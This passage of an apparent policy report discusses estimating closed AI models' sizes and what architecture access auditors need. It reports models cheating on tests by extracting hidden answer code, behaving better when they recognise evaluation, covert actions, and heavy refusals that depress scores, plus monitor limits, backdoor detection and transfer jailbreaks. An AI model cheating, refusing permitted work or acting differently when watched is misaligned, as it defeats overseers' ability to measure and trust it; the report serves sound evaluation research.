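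The slope of 0.159 means that a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 points higher, so small differences in score produce large differences in estimated size. A drop of five points divides the estimate by 10^(0.05 ÷ 0.159), or 2.06. If GPT-5.5 had scored 77.6 per cent, its estimated size would have been about 2.3 trillion parameters. A one-point difference changes the estimate by about 16 per cent.

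The 90 per cent prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to about eight points of score. For GPT-5.5, it runs from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters.

Li checked the method by leaving out one open-weight model at a time, refitting the line to the others and predicting the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 per cent of models and within a factor of three for 86 per cent.

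The largest error was for Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters but was estimated at about 490 billion. Li links this to Nvidia's heavy post-training. The estimates for Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B were about four times too high. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but was estimated at about 18 billion. Li suspects that the model often refused to answer.

The error for a typical closed model may be larger than these tests suggest. Before fitting the line, Li excluded open-weight models that refused unusually often or whose post-training had damaged their performance. Li could identify those models as outliers because their sizes were known. An outsider can't tell whether a closed model scores low because it is small or because it has one of these problems.

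### Refusals and the Claude Opus estimates

A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. This produces an odd sequence of results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, measured without extended reasoning.

| Model | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion |

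Taken literally, the estimates imply that Anthropic shrank its Opus model by about four fifths in two releases. Li attributes the drop in estimated size to refusals, which became much more frequent in the later models. This effect can be large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent of tier 5 questions and scored 72.6 per cent overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent and scored 51.1 per cent. By Li's formula, that gap in scores corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size. Li therefore treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. This is reasonable, although we can't be sure that a model would have correctly answered the questions it refused.

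An alternative is to deduct points for wrong answers, which lowers the scores of models that guess but not of those that refuse. Li tried several penalties.

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | R² | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 5.3 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 538 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 5.2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 916 billion |
| 1 | 0.934 | 5.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
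| 2 | 0.920 | 5.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

Without a penalty, GPT-4.1 appears to be four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7. With the largest penalty, it appears slightly smaller. The fit to open-weight models is about equally good in every row, so it doesn't help determine which order is right. Li now uses no penalty because this leaves fewer settings to adjust towards a preferred answer, but that doesn't make the estimates for cautious models more accurate.

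Extended reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 11, probably because Claude refused more often. Across 30 pairs, it raised scores by an average of 2.3 points.

### Why total parameters matter more for knowledge

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration set, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41 per cent. This is probably because different experts store different facts. The model needs only a few experts to answer any one question, but over a thousand questions on unrelated subjects it can draw on all of them. At a given total size, a mixture-of-experts model scored about 2 to 4 points higher than a dense one.

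The difference may be smaller than those percentages suggest. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) examined the first version of Li's data and pointed out that most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that makes any relationship look weaker. They found a median prediction error of a factor of 1.69 with the active count and 1.49 with the total.

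### Knowledge and the age of a model

Newer models score higher on reasoning tests than older models of the same size, a trend that Xiao and colleagues call the Densing Law, so a calibration curve based on these tests soon becomes outdated. Li tested whether factual knowledge follows the same trend, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it did, the factual knowledge score of a model of fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may have been zero.

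Scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose by about 2 points a month for models of the same size. The R² between these scores and size was only 0.52, compared with 0.90 for the knowledge probes on the same models. Evaluators therefore have good reason to infer size from factual questions, and they can compare a new model with two-year-old open-weight models.

Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis in several ways and also found almost no change over time. They don't think this result refutes the Densing Law in general, since Xiao and colleagues didn't intend the law to describe the recall of rare facts. The stability could end if, as a reader of their post suggested, developers stop training on the most obscure text because it isn't worth the cost. Future models would then know less for their size, and the method would underestimate their parameter counts.

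### How GPT-5.5 went from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

Li's first version, from April 2026, drew attention for estimating that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and found two problems. One was that the code did not match the paper's scoring method. Each wrong answer lost a point, so a model could score below zero on a tier. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the scores of small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. It therefore flattened the line relating score to size, so the same high score gave a larger size estimate.

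They also found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They presented this figure as evidence that the method was sensitive to its settings and remained unsure of GPT-5.5's true size.

Li replied that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the work in about four days, and that the work couldn't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. Li also listed results for ten combinations of scoring rule and calibration set, which put GPT-5.5 between 1.9 trillion and 10.4 trillion parameters. The rule without a penalty gave 7.6 trillion in that reply and gives 4.7 trillion in the revised paper, so later changes to the data or the calibration models also changed the estimate considerably.

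The revised interval of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion is therefore probably too narrow. It reflects how much models scatter around one line, but not uncertainty about the scoring rule or the questions. It also depends on very few models above 1 trillion parameters, and none above 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be a useful test, since Li's formula predicts that it would score about 79 per cent.

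### Lower bounds from famous texts

Nikolić also uses memorisation but tries to establish only a minimum size. He gives models short fragments from 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and counts how often they predict the next word correctly. Nearly every developer's training data contains these texts, so differences in accuracy should depend mainly on how much a model can store. Nikolić can't inspect the training data to confirm this, but the models agreed closely on which texts were easiest (an average rank correlation of 0.91) and much less on four obscure texts (0.43).

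He calibrated the method on 19 dense open-weight models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. When he left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so he halves the estimate to get a lower bound. He also tests whether a model is significantly more accurate than each reference model, and takes the size of the largest one it beats as a second lower bound. The final lower bound is the higher of the two.

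He applied the method to 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, and none of the final bounds exceeded the true size. This result is encouraging, but with so few models, it is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 17 per cent. The bounds were often far below the true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion total parameters, the bound was 111 billion.

Nikolić argues that the estimate, before halving, should never exceed a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count. But for WizardLM-2 8x22B, the unhalved estimate was 302 billion, and the model has 176 billion parameters. His lower bound held for this model only because he had halved the estimate.

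The table compares some of his results for closed models with Li's.

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
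| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion (calculated from its score) | 9 billion to 88 billion | 49 billion |

Li's estimates are compatible with Nikolić's lower bounds for the first four models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Li's estimate is below Nikolić's bound, probably because the model refuses many of Li's questions. Li's scores also imply that Haiku 4.5 is about a third of the size of Anthropic's previous small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas Nikolić's bound is higher for Haiku 4.5 (49 billion parameters) than for 3.5 Haiku (35 billion).

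### What evaluators can do with the estimates

Outsiders can rank models whose sizes differ greatly. If the errors in two of Li's estimates are independent, the estimates must differ by a factor of about five for an evaluator to be 90 per cent confident that the difference is real. This precision is enough to tell a company's flagship from its smallest model, but usually not to rank two companies' flagships. In the table above, Li's estimate is higher for GPT-4.1 than for Claude Opus 4.6, but Nikolić's bound for GPT-4.1 is only a quarter of the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

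Knowledge estimates can also expose implausible claims about size. Suppose a provider tells customers that a model has between 5 billion and 15 billion parameters, one of the ranges on the EU's documentation form, and the model scores 70 per cent on Li's questions. Li's formula then gives an estimate of about 760 billion parameters, with an interval from 240 billion to 2.4 trillion, so the evaluator should ask the provider to explain. The model might be looking facts up online, for example. A surprisingly low score is weaker evidence because the model may have refused to answer some questions. Smaller misstatements would go unnoticed because the intervals are wide. Li's interval for Claude Sonnet 5, from 183 billion to 1.9 trillion, covers parts of three ranges on the form.

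Li's questions can also help an evaluator choose related models for comparison. Separately trained models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so for 56 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did so for less than 10 per cent, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model for GPT-5.1. Each comparison uses only 7 to 71 questions. Llama 3.1 70B also shared many mistakes with unrelated models, probably because their developers had trained them on text it generated.

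None of these methods describes a closed model's architecture well enough to judge its risks. Li's result gives only the total parameter count, and doesn't show whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts. If GPT-5.5 is a mixture of experts with an active share similar to that of the open-weight models in the first section (about 3 to 6 per cent), it could have between 44 billion and 850 billion active parameters. An estimate of its training compute would therefore be uncertain by a factor of about 20, even if OpenAI published the number of training tokens.

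NightVision comes closest to measuring what matters for monitorability, because response time depends on how many layers a model runs. But it presumably can't tell a looped block from extra layers, and its errors are so large that it would miss many design changes. For example, GLM-5.4's second pass increased the number of layer runs by an estimated 36 per cent, which is less than NightVision's average depth error when given the true width. Evaluators still have to ask the developer whether a closed model loops its layers or whether its agents share internal memory.

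## Architecture and size information in independent audits

Contracted testers and auditors are well placed to ask a developer about a closed model's design, because their agreements let the developer share information without publishing it. A description of the design is enough for some tests, but others require access to the weights or activations.

### Choosing tests

According to Casper and colleagues, information about how a developer built a model helps auditors design tests, anticipate problems and trace them to their source. One of their examples is fine-tuning, which an auditor might use to find out whether a little further training brings out a dangerous ability. It works well only with carefully chosen code and settings, which can take weeks or months to find. An auditor who has to start from scratch might choose badly, fail to bring out the ability and wrongly conclude that the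 model doesn't have it.

Architecture also affects which tests are relevant. If a model loops its layers, the auditor should ask to test it with more loops than it normally runs. If a developer's agents share internal memory, the auditor can't rely on reading the messages they send each other.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's best-behaved product and misses a riskier model, such as an internal research version or one fine-tuned for a particular customer. A list of the company's models, with the size and design of each, would help the auditor see what the tests don't cover. For looped models, the list should also give the number of loops in each version.

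An auditor with access to activations needs to know the architecture to plan the work. Each of the 32 layers in the 6.74-billion-parameter decoder from the first section outputs 4,096 numbers per token, for a total of 131,072. At two bytes each, recording all of them for a million tokens of test conversations takes about 262 gigabytes. If the model ran its layers twice, recording both passes would take 524 gigabytes, and an auditor who didn't know about the second pass might record only the first.

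Parameter count is less useful than architecture for choosing tests, though it can provide a rough expected score and a reason to test larger models more thoroughly for memorised text.

### Carrying over results from open models

An auditor with only black-box access to a closed model can study an open-weight model in full, then check whether the findings apply to the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used this approach. Researchers used the internals of an open model to find text that bypassed its safeguards, then sent the same text to the closed models.

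Researchers could test attacks developed on other models against GPT-4 without knowing its architecture, because they could tell from its answers whether an attack worked. But if such an attack fails, the auditor can't conclude that the closed model is robust, because an attack built from that model's own gradients might have succeeded.

Architecture matters more when the auditor can't test whether a finding from an open model holds for the closed one. Suppose researchers find that a monitor reading an open model's chain of thought catches most attempts at sabotage. An auditor might expect a similar result for a closed model that is an ordinary transformer of similar depth, but has reason to doubt it if the closed model runs its layers many times between tokens. Training also affects monitorability, so a matching architecture doesn't settle the question. Knowing the architecture mostly helps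 auditors rule out unsuitable comparisons.

### Checking the developer's claims

Auditors can compare a developer's description of a model with its records. Suppose a developer says that it trained a mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this takes about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose also that, according to its records, the developer used 8 million hours of H100 time for the project, enough for at most 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

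If the developer's account is complete, the chips ran at about 31 per cent of their peak speed. If they ran at the 50 per cent that the European Commission assumed in its example, they did 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and leaves 5.4 × 10²⁴ unexplained. The developer may have used the rest for reinforcement learning, an abandoned run or a model it didn't mention. The auditor would need training logs to find out, and would have had no reason to request them without the active parameter count.

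Brundage and colleagues call this kind of record-keeping compute accounting and list the comparison of declared and logged compute among the information an auditor might receive. They note that it is technically difficult and that auditors in shorter engagements will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

Some safety claims also depend on a model's design, such as the OpenAI chief scientist's statement about Astra's depth, which an auditor could check with Google DeepMind's program. Auditors need to know when an earlier result no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop holding. A finding that depends on a readable chain of thought could reasonably lapse if the developer adds loops or latent reasoning.

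### What requires the weights or activations

The table simplifies a longer one by Casper and colleagues that matches audit techniques to the access they need.

| Task | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Run test sets, write attacks by hand, or try attacks found on open models | Queries only |
| Search for attacks using the probabilities the model assigns to tokens | Token probabilities |
| Search for attacks using gradients | Gradients |
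| Attack the model's internal numbers directly, or study its mechanisms | Weights or activations |
| Train the model further to bring out hidden abilities | Fine-tuning |
| Review the developer's methods, data and code | Documentation, data and code |

An architecture description belongs in the last row. It can make the other tasks more efficient, but it can't replace the access they require.

In a latent-space attack, the auditor changes the model's activations instead of the input text. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way because the model represents more abstract ideas internally. An auditor who knows that the model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 knows where to make such changes, but can't make them without access to the running model.

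Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show why internal access can support stronger conclusions. An auditor who can only query the model can collect its conversations with conservative and liberal users and check whether the answers pander to them. If the auditor can also see the model's activations, they can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and a failed classifier might mean that the auditor looked in the wrong place.

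### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its code, and they give several reasons not to rely on one. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor chooses. The auditor sees only the behaviour of the whole system, and may not be able to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

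Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always get at least black-box access, mainly because its results are clearly evidence about the system itself, whereas a design document might be out of date or describe a different version. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, cost less to run, and work before release. Auditors can use the same tests on every system without rewriting them when a developer changes its training methods.

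Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the developer's claim is true, much as a court presumes innocence, and sets how strong the evidence must be to reject it. Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with no more than 2 per cent of harmful requests. An auditor sends 400 such requests and the model complies with 16. If the true rate were 2 per cent, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of it complying with 16 or more, so the auditor would have good grounds to reject the claim without knowing the model's architecture or weights.

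The same approach shows that queries aren't enough to verify a claim that the model has no backdoor. If all 400 test prompts produce normal answers, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.75 per cent of similar prompts would trigger abnormal behaviour. But an attacker's secret trigger is unlikely to appear in any similar prompt, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether there is a backdoor.

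The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, because it can't show a developer's intentions or whether its staff followed good practice. They suggest also giving auditors token probabilities or related open-source models where necessary. The papers still disagree about how much more access auditors should usually get. Casper and colleagues want internal access whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary and that audits can't be tailored to every system if they are to work at scale.

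That last point is a fair argument against requiring a detailed architecture description for every audit, but it is weaker for tests that rely on the chain of thought, which assume that the model reasons mostly in text. If a model does much of its reasoning in latent steps, a standard test can give a reassuring result because the auditor has little text to read. Asking the developer whether the model reasons in this way would take almost no effort and wouldn't require a different test for each model.

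The endpoint an auditor queries may not match the public service, which qualifies Cen and Alur's argument that black-box evidence is about the actual system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors in longer engagements check whether the two match, partly by comparing statistical signatures of the outputs.

### Apollo Research's argument for white-box access

By 2026, evaluators had a more specific reason to want internal access, because models that recognise a test may behave better during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume this affects every black-box test. Apollo published it in May with AVERI, the auditing organisation of Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

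In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to see whether thinking about being tested affected its behaviour. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic found signs of this recognition in the activations of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent in the written reasoning. An evaluator who read only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

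Apollo Research asks for the following access:

- **Raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards.** It considers these the minimum for detecting test awareness that a model expresses in writing.
- **Intermediate activations.** Evaluators could use these to look for test awareness or deceptive goals that a model doesn't express.
- **Steerable endpoints.** Where a developer can suppress a model's internal sense that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to query the model in that state.
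- **Parity with internal evaluators.** If a developer's own tests relied on some form of access, outsiders should get the equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

The evidence is stronger for some of these requests than for others. The o3 experiment shows that evaluators need to edit a model's reasoning, which ordinary services don't allow, but it didn't require weights or activations. Anthropic's results better support the request for activations. Apollo also tests models for developers, so it would be among the organisations given this access.

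Apollo does not ask developers for a model's architecture or parameter count. Access to activations would reveal part of the design anyway, since the length of each activation vector is the model's width and the number of vectors per token shows how many layers the model runs. Steerable endpoints would reveal much less, because the developer makes any changes inside the model and the evaluator sees only the output. Through them, a developer could provide some of the benefits of white-box access while keeping the model's design private.

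### Where access taxonomies place architecture

Brundage and colleagues define white-box access as full visibility into a model's weights, architecture, training data and internal components. But their appendix on types of access lists detailed architecture documentation under "system information", with evaluation results and compute records, and lists weights under "system access". The appendix also has an entry for routing algorithms, which covers both mixture-of-experts models and services that choose between several models.

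The difference matters because the paper ties access to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | Typical length | Main access to the model | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with chain of thought and token scores | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, with compute records and samples of training logs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
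| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings | Possibly late 2027 |

If architecture counts as white-box access, an auditor would be entitled to see it only at AAL-3 and above, which Brundage and colleagues didn't yet consider feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under that reading, auditors in the near future could see how much compute a company used but not the architecture they would need to interpret that figure.

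The appendix offers a more sensible arrangement. At AAL-2, developers could provide a document giving the number of layers, loops and active parameters, or they could provide a shorter form at AAL-1. This document is far less sensitive than the weights, and reading it takes much less time than a white-box investigation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a short questionnaire about architecture would add very little to the price.

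In the same month, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more detailed taxonomy that separates access to the model, information about the model and the time available. The information falls into four groups: training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluations and safety measures. The paper defines three access levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information).

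The model's architecture and size don't appear at any of the three levels. The word "architecture" is used only for other components, such as filters that block harmful requests (from AL1 up) and the scaffolding that runs an agent (at AL3). An evaluator at the highest level would receive a detailed breakdown of the training data but no explicit description of the model itself.

Charnock and colleagues don't explain this omission, but their method probably accounts for much of it. They based the taxonomy largely on published evaluation reports, existing standards and earlier recommendations, and companies rarely describe their architecture to evaluators in those reports. They also focus on tests of dangerous abilities, where the immediate question is what the model can do. Finally, they treat architectural details as intellectual property that needs protection, citing the risk that evaluators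 could use token probabilities to work out a model's width.

The omission matters least at AL3, because an evaluator with full access to activations can learn much of the design directly. It matters most at AL1, where evaluators get the raw chain of thought but no information about how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down. One entry in the taxonomy comes close to covering this information, "techniques for achieving CoT faithfulness", meaning ways to make the chain of thought reflect the model's real reasoning, but Charnock and colleagues don't list it for any of the three levels.

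Even the basic labels differ between papers, so an auditor who reports "grey-box access" hasn't told readers exactly what the developer provided.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Not listed | Grey-box in the glossary, but part of AAL-1 | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
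| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | White-box | A form of deeper access | Grey-box |
| Architecture | Outside-the-box, through hyperparameters and documentation | White-box in the glossary, system information in the appendix | Not listed |
| Parameter count | Not listed by name | Not listed by name | Not listed |

### AEF-1 and the EU Code of Practice

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, information about the training process and data, the developer's existing evaluation results, and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. An evaluator assessing monitorability could argue that the access requirement covers opaque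 serial depth, but this would be hard to argue for a test of biological knowledge.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators of the most capable models "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively, though they stress that the Code is open to interpretation. In their reading, evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

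Where appropriate, the Code also entitles evaluation teams to the model specification, system prompt, training data, test sets and past results. "Model specification" is ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues use it for a document that sets out a model's intended behaviour and design choices, like the one OpenAI publishes. Brundage and colleagues use "model specifications" for a category that includes architectural details and hyperparameters. An evaluator could request architectural details under the second meaning, but a developer could reasonably reply that the Code means the first.

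Researchers also disagree about whether the state of the art should include access to activations. In January, Charnock and colleagues placed white-box access beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. Apollo Research wants governments to make deeper access, including activations, part of the state of the art. It notes that the Code already lists activations, gradients and token scores as possible forms of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators. If regulators define the state of the art by what developers currently allow, developers can keep the standard low by refusing access. Apollo's parity rule avoids this problem by comparing outsiders' access with that of the developer's own staff.

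Apollo also suggests writing access requirements into US government procurement, using the AI evaluation provisions of the 2026 defence authorisation act. California's reporting duty for large developers doesn't require them to give evaluators a description of the model.

### What METR received

METR's reviews provide the best public record of what developers tell outside evaluators. When reviewing GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities, and its monitoring of the model's reasoning, were not misleading. Lucas Sato, replying on the forum LessWrong to a question about the published evaluation, wrote that METR had redacted some details and wording of the checklist, and that none of its redactions affected its conclusions.

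The later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a fuller summary of OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI told METR that it hadn't suppressed relevant abilities, hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. It also said there was no particular reason to expect the model's reasoning to be less monitorable than METR would assume, although the published wording of this assurance refers to GPT-5.

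METR concluded that the model involved "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives", but none of the assurances in its summary mentions architecture. METR writes that OpenAI provided some further details, so the conclusion may rest on those, on the assurance about monitorability, or on METR's general understanding of the model. Readers can't tell which, or whether OpenAI described the architecture or only confirmed that nothing important had changed.

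This conclusion mattered because METR had found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, and the new report relied on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max being one of them. METR forecast that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of no more than about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, assuming no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute. A major change in architecture could invalidate that assumption. METR took all of OpenAI's statements on trust.

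In 2026, METR moved from evaluating single models to evaluating whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The report's executive summary doesn't mention the architecture or size of any model.

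For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR lists what OpenAI provided:

- API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards
- API access with the raw chain of thought
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software for outside testers
- updated answers to important claims in the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report

The list includes no architecture document, parameter count or activations. The updated answers may have covered architecture, but METR's post doesn't reproduce them. The model access is close to AAL-1 as Brundage and colleagues define it.

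METR had trouble measuring the model's abilities because it cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable, but judged from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Size and training compute would have been another rough check, though too imprecise to choose between 11 and 71 hours.

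If the public review had stated the model's depth, outsiders would have had a baseline when the dispute over Astra began in September. Even if OpenAI gave METR that information in June, METR could not have published it without OpenAI's permission.

### METR's caveats about independence

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says it understood this review to be a check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was subject to the same approval requirement.

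The companies had less control over the Frontier Risk Report. They could not veto the industry-wide publication, and METR sent them a draft a week in advance to notify them, without asking for approval. Until they approved the use of their non-public information, they could withdraw without METR announcing it. They could also redact or anonymise that information. METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and admits that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected some of its decisions.

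METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it model access and free tokens. A company that dislikes a report could presumably stop providing them.

These arrangements make architecture information less useful to the public than to the evaluator. An evaluator who learns under a non-disclosure agreement that a model runs its layers four times can plan better tests, but may be able to publish only the conclusion that the design poses no new risk. Casper and colleagues argue that to interpret an audit, readers need to know what access the auditors had. For architecture, an audit report could explain this without revealing the design, by stating whether the developer described the design, whether the auditor checked the description, and which conclusions depend on it.

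Evaluators also need a way to report a refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow, with a fair process for resolving disputes. For example, if a developer refused to disclose the maximum number of loops its model could run, the auditor could decline to rely on the chain of thought as evidence that the model is safe, and explain why in the report.

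## Reasons for withholding, and disclosure to a limited audience

The best-known refusal to publish a model's design is one sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report cites "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as reasons for omitting the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It does not explain how publishing any of these details would help a competitor or make the model less safe.

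The sentence covered very different kinds of information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the scoring sheet for GPT-4 in the second transparency index, quotes it as the reason for a score of zero on data size. That indicator required precision to only one significant figure, such as "4 trillion tokens".

In the same report, OpenAI said it would give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. Its reasons for not publishing those details therefore don't rule out disclosing them to a regulator or an evaluator bound by a contract.

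### Competition and trade secrets

A rival that knows a model's active parameter count can estimate the cost of running the model and, from its price, the developer's profit margin. The rival can also learn how large a model it might need to build to compete. A rough count is enough for both purposes. Outside estimates already give rivals some of this information, but Li's 90 per cent interval spans a factor of ten, and a published figure of "about 1 trillion" would be much more precise.

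An exact parameter count adds little commercial information but can give clues about the design. In the 6.74-billion-parameter decoder from the first section, one side of every matrix equals the width, so the total must be a multiple of the width. The full count, 6,738,149,376, is a multiple of 4,096 and 8,192 but not of 5,120. A rival who had every digit could therefore rule out a width of 5,120, but could not tell from this alone whether the width was 4,096 or 8,192. Rounding the count to 6.7 billion removes the clue, and evaluators would not need the other digits.

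The competition argument is strongest for a detailed design, because a rival could copy it. Even there, the general idea may already be public. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that the open-weight model Nanbeige 4.2 used a looped design before the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, and he traces the idea to an earlier research paper on "mixture of recursions". Nanbeige's developers reported that two passes gave the best trade-off, and that more passes barely improved the model but made training much slower and more expensive. OpenAI's trade secret, if it has one, would be how it made looping work in a much larger model, and confirming that Astra loops some layers would not reveal that.

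Open-weight developers publish both the design and the size of their models and stay in business, which suggests that disclosure doesn't ruin a company. But some of them may have less to lose, since openness can attract customers to them, while a company with a lead could lose it by disclosing. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point about feasibility. At least one of the ten developers in their 2023 index met 82 of the 100 indicators when each indicator is counted separately, although no single developer met more than 54. One company's disclosure doesn't show that another could disclose the same thing without harm, but it does put the burden on the other company to explain what the harm would be.

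Companies also disclose details they previously withheld when they choose to. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes Nvidia's chief executive on the number of chips used to train Astra. OpenAI had listed hardware among the things it wouldn't disclose for GPT-4, but its president, Greg Brockman, said publicly that Astra was its first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Rivals can learn little from a chip count without the length of the run or the model's size, but the same is true of a rough parameter count on its own.

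### Theft, attack and copying

The "safety implications" in the GPT-4 report could mean that disclosing details would help someone steal the model, attack it or build another like it. Disclosing the parameter count would affect each of these risks differently.

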